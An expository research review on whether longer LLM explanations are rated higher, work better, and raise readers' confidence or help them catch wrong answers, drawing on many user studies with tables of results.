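Longer explanations may be less likely to be entirely correct. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an explanation with two claims is entirely correct about 90% of the time, but one with ten claims only about 60% of the time.

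A high score on one of these qualities doesn't guarantee a high score on another. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether explanations helped them understand how a model had reached its answer. The model's reasoning traces, the text it produced while working on the question, were rated lowest, with 56.5% of responses calling them helpful. Explanations generated separately, after the answer, were rated highest. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated one decision aid as more helpful but performed better with another.

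### Do readers rate longer explanations higher?

Some studies have found that longer explanations are rated better. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the word counts of explanations for recommendations correlated at 0.46 with people's ratings and at 0.51 with language models' ratings. People and models also gave higher ratings to texts that a standard readability formula scored as harder to read. Raters may have valued the detail, or long and difficult texts may have impressed them. The ratings are weak evidence of correctness, because the language models preferred explanations based only on a user's history, even though the claims these explanations made about the user's preferences and the recommender's workings could not be factually correct.

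*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports that people tended to judge GPT-4's longer explanations more readable. The paper calls this length bias but suggests that the longer explanations were more detailed and specific. If so, the preference may have been reasonable.

*CLUES* (Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava, 2022) found almost no correlation between the length of an explanation and how helpful people rated it. People wrote the explanations after looking at about 15 labelled examples of something, such as mushrooms. Each explanation was a rule for classifying new examples, such as "Mushrooms with pungent or foul odors are poisonous." Other people then classified new examples using only these rules and rated each rule from 1 (not helpful) to 4 (mostly helpful in prediction). The average rating was 2.78.

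These raters had just tried to use the explanations, so length alone may have impressed them less. Extra words can also make a rule apply to more mushrooms, as "or foul" does, or to fewer, as "and white gills" does. However, the rules averaged only about 16 tokens, so the result may not hold for explanations of several paragraphs. Menon and colleagues also averaged the ratings at each length before computing the correlation, so a length with a single rule could count as much as a length shared by many rules.

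An accurate explanation can still be too detailed. MacNeil, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences from Using Code Explanations Generated by Large Language Models*, added GPT-3's explanations to an e-book on web programming. For each piece of code, students could open a line-by-line explanation, a summary or a list of concepts. Explaining one small program line by line took five bullet points, but one sentence was enough to say that it counted requests to a server.

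Students opened the line-by-line explanations most often, 103 times out of 176, perhaps because that button came first, but rated them the least useful of the three types. With only 45 usable ratings, the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all the explanations that scored 1 or 2 out of 5 were correct. Some of these gave too much detail about mundane parts of the code, while others were of the wrong type or mixed code with prose. Most students who answered the question said they already knew what the code did, so beginners might have found the detail more useful.

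Schuff and colleagues made a more direct comparison by showing participants different explanations for the same set of correct answers. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers from Wikipedia passages and selects sentences to support its answer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the selected sentences helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether they helped them understand how the system had found it.

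| Sentences shown with the correct answer | Average words | Helped to check the answer | Helped to understand the system | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant ones | 58 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 41 |
| All those available | 924 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 75 |
| Random irrelevant ones | 56 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 44 |

Showing 16 times as many words did not raise either rating, and readers took almost twice as long. Replacing the relevant sentences with irrelevant ones of about the same total length lowered both ratings by nearly four points. Only five people rated each version, so the smaller gap between the short and long versions could be chance. The long version scored slightly higher for usability on a separate questionnaire about the whole system, at 86 out of 100 compared with 83.

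### Do longer explanations work better?

The best evidence that longer explanations can be more useful comes from research on the inner workings of language models. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and another model can then describe what each feature responds to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared descriptions with requested lengths of 15, 30 and 60 words for the same 2,240 features, testing how well each description predicted a ranking based on the feature's activity.

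| Words requested | Average words written | Rankings entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

The researchers set the word limit themselves, and about 12 extra words raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. But a larger limit also lets a model include more information, so the gain doesn't show that padding would help.

Explanations can also help a model answer new questions. In-context learning guides a model with a few solved examples in the prompt, without further training. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (August 2026) added an explanation of the answer to each of six examples. They tested four models on six tasks, using explanations written by the tested model, GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. The table gives average explanation length and accuracy for randomly chosen examples.

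| Task | No explanations | The model's own | GPT-4o-mini's | o3-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 79.1% | 51 words, 75.3% | 39 words, 79.9% | 30 words, 78.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.4% | 60 words, 71.1% | 23 words, 70.1% | 27 words, 60.8% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 61 words, 55.6% | 42 words, 80.1% | 39 words, 81.4% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 60 words, 87.7% | 44 words, 90.0% | 34 words, 91.6% |
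| Judging causes | 61.9% | 68 words, 65.0% | 61 words, 65.0% | 44 words, 65.4% |
| School mathematics | 72.4% | 88 words, 69.0% | 72 words, 76.8% | 48 words, 76.5% |

The models' own explanations were the longest on every task but led to the best accuracy of the three sets on only one. Of the GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini sets, the shorter one led to better accuracy on four of the six tasks, though most of the gaps were under two points. On the second task, people's explanations averaged 11 words and led to 72.6% accuracy, the highest for any source but barely better than with no explanations.

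Dhaini and colleagues found no clear link between length and usefulness, but said that controlled experiments were still needed. The longest explanations also had a different format, with three numbered steps. Some of them came from small models, whose weak writing could have hidden a benefit of length.

Another of their tests shows that usefulness depends heavily on content. They swapped explanations between examples of the same task, which should leave the typical length about the same. Swapping lowered average accuracy by 10 points for GPT-4o-mini's explanations and by 6 points for o3-mini's.

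Longer explanations do not necessarily influence people's choices more, either. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), the difference in length between the explanations for more and less sustainable options did not significantly predict which option people chose. The estimate was imprecise, compatible with anything from 16% lower to 84% higher odds of a sustainable choice for each step in the length difference.

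The researchers did not adjust their main results for length because describing a benefit or mentioning what other people do takes extra words, so adjusting could have removed part of the effect they were measuring. Changing someone's choice also does not necessarily benefit that person.

### Longer reasoning is not a longer explanation

Two studies from 2026 linked longer output to worse results, but both counted the reasoning a model produced before or while writing its explanation. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), models had to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. Doubling the total output was associated with 44.3% lower odds of success, as judged by a language model. If the chance of success was 50%, it would be about 36% at twice the length. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each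 pair of statements was to reconcile, though their measure may not have captured all of the difficulty.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps another model predict its behaviour. Explanations were slightly less helpful when the reasoning traces were longer, but harder questions may have both lengthened the reasoning and made the behaviour harder to predict. The result also doesn't show whether a longer explanation of the same reasoning would be more or less helpful.

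Faithfulness is hard to measure. Dhaini and colleagues used two automatic tests to classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful, and the tests disagreed about half the time, as often as two coin tosses would. A correlation between length and the results of either test would therefore be hard to interpret.

### Other automatic scores also mislead

An alternative to counting words is to measure how closely an explanation matches one that people have approved. Schuff and colleagues compared such scores with the ratings of 75 people, using ten real HotpotQA systems and five artificial ones. Most of the rank correlations were below 0.5. A statistical analysis that grouped related measures put word count and sentence count in a group with none of the human ratings. But eight of the ten real systems produced explanations averaging 54 to 58 words, so the study had little chance of detecting an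 effect of length among them.

The leaderboard's main score combines the match for answers with the match for supporting sentences. It also seemed to become less meaningful over time, as its correlation with human ratings fell from moderately positive to low and sometimes negative across successive 12-month periods. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, because developers were competing for a high score. That is plausible, but the ten systems covered about three years, so a typical period would have contained only three or four. Later systems may also have been more alike in quality, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody had exploited the score.

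Rewarding brevity reverses the problem. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, used GPT-4o to turn numerical explanations of predictions into short narratives. For a house price, the input might list living area and building materials, with the amount each adds to or subtracts from the prediction. A conciseness score from 0 to 4 then depends on the number of words, L, the number of features in the input, F, and a chosen limit of M words per feature:

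- If L is at most F × M, the score is 4.
- If L is between F × M and 2 × F × M, the score is 4 × (2 − L / (F × M)).
- If L is at least 2 × F × M, the score is 0.

With two features and a limit of 15 words each, a narrative can have 30 words before it loses points. A 45-word narrative scores 4 × (2 − 45/30), or 2. If the writer leaves out one feature and cuts the text to 22 words, the score rises to 4, because the limit depends on the number of features in the input, not in the narrative. The score also can't detect false statements, so changing "raises the price" to "lowers the price" has no effect. A word count can't detect them either, but it rewards padding instead of omission.

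Zytek and colleagues combined scores for conciseness, accuracy, completeness and fluency, each worth up to 4 points. Without sample narratives to imitate, GPT-4o got full marks for accuracy and completeness but only 0.85 for conciseness. Five human-written samples raised conciseness to 3.67, but accuracy fell to 3.11 and completeness to 3.29. A mix of one human-written and three generated samples gave similar conciseness, at 3.73, with a smaller loss of accuracy and completeness, both at 3.80.

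Adding the scores together can still hide a serious failure. On one set of predictions about malicious PDF files, the narratives averaged 3.95 for conciseness and 0 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect the grading model marked phrases such as "larger file size" as wrong because it had no typical sizes to compare them with. Despite the zero, these narratives totalled 10.8 out of 16, close to the 11.3 for the wordy narratives with full marks for accuracy and completeness. It would be safer to reject inaccurate or incomplete narratives first, and use length only to choose among the rest.

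## How the length of an explanation affects its readers

People often read a model's explanation to decide whether to believe its answer. A longer explanation could help by giving them more to check, but it could also make a wrong answer look well supported. Several experiments have measured how confident readers become and whether they catch mistakes, because asking readers whether they liked an explanation can't show which effect it had.

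### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a reader's confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Someone who is 70% confident in each of 100 answers is perfectly calibrated if 70 of them are right. Discrimination is how well a reader's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly and four incorrectly, and two readers estimate how likely each answer is to be right:

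| Reader | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dana, with longer explanations | 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Emil | 90% | 70% | 0.34 | 1 |

To find the calibration error, we group the answers by stated confidence and take the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each group. We then average the gaps, weighted by group size. Emil's error is 0.6 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.7 − 0|, or 0.34. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

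Dana can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but she starts out perfectly calibrated because her confidence in every answer is 60%, which is how often the model is right. Emil is always more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but he still trusts the wrong ones far too much. When longer explanations raise Dana's confidence in every answer by 20 points, her calibration gets worse and she gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If she had started at 40%, the same rise would have made her perfectly calibrated. Whether extra confidence does harm therefore depends on how confident readers already were.

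### Longer explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied both the length of explanations and how certain they sounded. Each of three groups of about 60 people judged answers from a different model. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each person saw 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose many questions the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

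Every explanation began by saying that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and came in one of three lengths:

| Version | Content | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Stated certainty, with reasons of any length | 64–115 words, depending on the model |
| Short | Stated certainty, with reasons in as few words as possible | 24–34 words |
| Certainty only | A sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" | 9 words |

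Each question appeared about equally often in all nine combinations, so differences in confidence came from the explanation and not from the question.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident after short explanations than after bare statements of certainty, and more confident still after long ones. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, were over 100 for short explanations against bare statements and 25 for long explanations against short. Both are strong evidence of a difference, but they don't measure its size. If the second test compared each of the 179 participants' average confidence at the two lengths, a factor of 25 implies a modest difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

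The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that there was no real difference. The stated certainty was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so readers who saw only that had to rely on their own knowledge.

This experiment did not test padding, because the longer explanations contained more reasons. Apparently, these reasons were about as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones, and so did not justify more confidence. Some of the texts were also odd, because the prompts told the models how sure to sound. One short explanation expressed doubt about the correct answer, A, and then stated that the answer was D.

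Ordinary explanations were not much more informative, however. Other groups, who saw the models' default explanations, achieved discrimination of only about 0.59 to 0.60. Discrimination based on the models' internal probabilities for their answers reached 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

Higher confidence probably did little harm in this experiment, because few participants could have improved on the model's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Unjustified confidence would do more harm if it stopped someone from looking up the answer or asking an expert.

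A few words about certainty helped readers more than a paragraph of reasons, provided that the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, these were responses with "not sure" when the model's probability was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 across the three groups, and calibration also improved. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result, but for GPT-3.5 the average discrimination over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65.

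### Catching a wrong answer

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether the length of a model's response affects how often people notice that it is wrong. They gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from a critical-thinking test, each with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and asked whether each response was correct. Eight responses were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers afterwards divided them into three groups by length.

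The table gives the estimated rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct response | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |
| Caught an incorrect response | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |

People accepted 72% of the correct short responses and 75% of the incorrect ones, so they showed no ability to tell them apart. They did little better with long responses, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 69% of the incorrect ones. The difference was large only for medium-length responses, where they accepted 81% of the correct ones and 46% of the incorrect ones.

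The result suggests that a medium length may be best, but the evidence is limited. If we treat the estimates as independent, their intervals imply that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between medium and long about 7% of the time. For the gap between medium and short, the figure is about 2%.

A more serious problem is that each item had only one response, so length was tied to the item. The seven flawed responses were spread over three length groups, an average of just over two per group. If one or two of the medium-length responses contained unusually obvious errors, that could account for much of the apparent advantage. Friedman and colleagues allowed for differences between items in their analysis, but with so few items it is hard to separate an item's difficulty from the effect of response length. They recommend that future studies use responses of 50, 100 and 150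 words with the same content.

The planted errors were also unusual. The researchers changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so the response contradicted itself. One participant noticed "a switch at the end". A medium-length response might contain enough reasoning to reveal such a contradiction without making it hard to find. When a model makes a mistake in the reasoning itself, the conclusion may follow from that mistake, so the best length could be different.

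Readers may also skim longer texts. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people using a health chatbot that gave long answers were more likely to report scanning them for relevant information, while people given shorter answers more often read the whole text. When asked about length, the first group tended to say they valued the long answers. Only 11 people were in that group, but their comments show how someone can appreciate a long answer without reading all of it. Friedman and colleagues did not measure reading time, so it is unclear whether skimming affected their results.

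### Adding an explanation to a bare answer

Other experiments compare answers with and without an explanation. An explanation lengthens an answer but also gives the reader reasons, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of length. They do show whether the added text makes readers more discerning or just more willing to agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that findings conflict on how explanations affect reliance.

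Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered these questions correctly. An AI system called Theta answered half the questions correctly and half incorrectly. It sometimes added a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, or both.

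| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them.

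More agreement can still improve people's final answers. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and an explanation raises agreement by a points when it is right and by b points when it is wrong. On a question with two possible answers, accuracy then changes by:

p × a − (1 − p) × b

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points when the model, Theta, was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Theta was right half the time, so overall accuracy rose by 3.2 points, from 44.5% to 47.7%. At these rates, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 29% of the time. But people caught fewer of Theta's mistakes when they saw explanations, which may matter more than average accuracy to a reader who needs protection from rare but serious errors.

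Detail helped readers when it exposed an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil had over two thirds of South America's population, but the figures given were about 213 million out of 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. A longer explanation can therefore give a careful reader more chances to notice a mistake, but this advantage disappears when the explanation for a wrong answer is consistent.

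### Persuasion without better judgement

An explanation can increase reliance on an AI's prediction without persuasive wording. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles had similar average word counts.

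People followed the model's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because readers found it overdone, but it slowed their decisions. Accuracy did not change significantly in any condition. If the model is right 70% of the time and agreement rises by 5 points for right and wrong predictions alike, the formula above gives an accuracy gain of only 2 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. A follow-up analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would make the gain even smaller.

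The kind of explanation may matter more. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 125 people with a high school education judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement, and half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of text with the answers:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
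|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both, though by under 4 points for wrong answers. These results in the table only partly support the researchers' conclusion that both kinds of explanation make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The researchers also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation.

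The most promising result came from showing people arguments both for and against, which led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of up to about 14 points could be due to chance. The two-sided format is worth testing in a larger trial, ideally against one-sided arguments of the same length.

Readers can also become much more confident without becoming much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question after seeing its answer to a related one. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of the first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which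 could easily be chance. They always saw the explanations in the second stage, so some of the added confidence may have come from practice.

The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a rule they can apply to the new question, but can mislead them when it contains a plausible but irrelevant detail. One participant abandoned a correct prediction about police officers because the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

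Language-model judges given the same kind of task gained 15 to 32 percentage points on average from explanations, far more than people did, although the judges could decline to make a prediction. Developers who use these judges in place of human readers could therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps them.

Explanations can also improve judgement substantially. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its predictions got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%, better than the model alone. They followed more of its right answers and rejected more of its wrong ones. One likely reason is that readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself,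 which they usually can't do with an unfamiliar fact about physics or history. Expert explanations raised accuracy to only 55.5%, so merely having an explanation to read was not enough to produce the larger gain.

### When length predicts little

The recommendation study *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, in which word count did not significantly predict choices, shows how wording can matter more than length. In two experiments, 529 people chose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their preferences. Everyone saw an explanation of how each option fitted those preferences. For some people, the explanations of the more sustainable options also mentioned sustainability in one of three ways:

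| What the explanation added | Average words | Chose a sustainable option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.1 | 51% |
| A plain fact, such as recyclable packaging | 29.0 | 54% |
| The benefit of that fact | 37.2 | 69% |
| What similar customers had chosen | 36.7 | 67% |

Explanations with nothing added were about five words longer than those with a plain fact, but no more effective. The two most effective kinds were also the longest, by about three words. The researchers reasonably counted those extra words as part of the treatment, but the average lengths were only about eight words apart, so the study provides little evidence about whether a page persuades people more than a paragraph.

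*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with about 400 people, has a similar limit. Tailoring a chatbot's answers to the user's situation made them 21 words longer on average. Length did not predict how far the conversation persuaded people, but the experiment could not separate the effect of length from that of tailoring because the two varied together.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) analysed logs of real tutoring conversations and found that each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. If the chance was 50%, it would fall to about 44%. The odds of renewed confusion were about 10% higher. Length may not be the cause, since students with harder problems may need longer replies and also be more likely to stay confused. At equal length,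 replies with concrete elaboration were associated with better understanding, so shortening a reply by removing its examples might make it harder to understand.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found no consistent link between the length of replies and difficulty in conversations. But in conversations about finance, longer replies predicted less misunderstanding when the text was hard to read, perhaps because dense replies need extra words to define their terms.

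### What a rating of a long explanation can show

A high rating shows that readers were satisfied with an explanation, and satisfied readers may ask fewer questions, even when the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people wanted to ask a follow-up question after 71% of Theta's right answers and 65% of its wrong ones when there was no explanation. When there was one, both figures fell to 28%.

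People rated how well Theta justified its answers on a 7-point scale, and their ratings were almost the same for right and wrong answers. Adding an explanation raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones. If a developer had tested only right answers, the rise of almost three points would have looked like proof that the explanations worked.

A helpfulness rating may also reflect a decision the reader has already made. In the false-trust study, people judged each answer before rating how helpful its explanation was. They had accepted 87% of the answers whose reasoning traces they called helpful, and 56% of their judgements of those answers were correct. When they called a trace unhelpful, they had accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Believing an answer may have made its trace seem helpful, so these figures do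 not show that helpful-looking traces cause mistakes.

A better rating also does not mean that an explanation will change what people do. In the recommendation study, people who read the plain sustainability facts rated the explanations about half a point higher on a seven-point scale for helping them choose, but they chose sustainable options hardly more often than people who saw no such facts. Ratings and usefulness can agree, however. On the LSAT questions, the model's explanations received the best ratings and also led to the highest accuracy.

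Developers can test whether readers' ratings reflect correctness by including wrong answers and comparing the ratings of explanations for right and wrong answers at similar lengths. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, these ratings differed by only 0.01 points when Theta gave an explanation alone, but by 0.55 when it also gave sources, which let readers check the answer.
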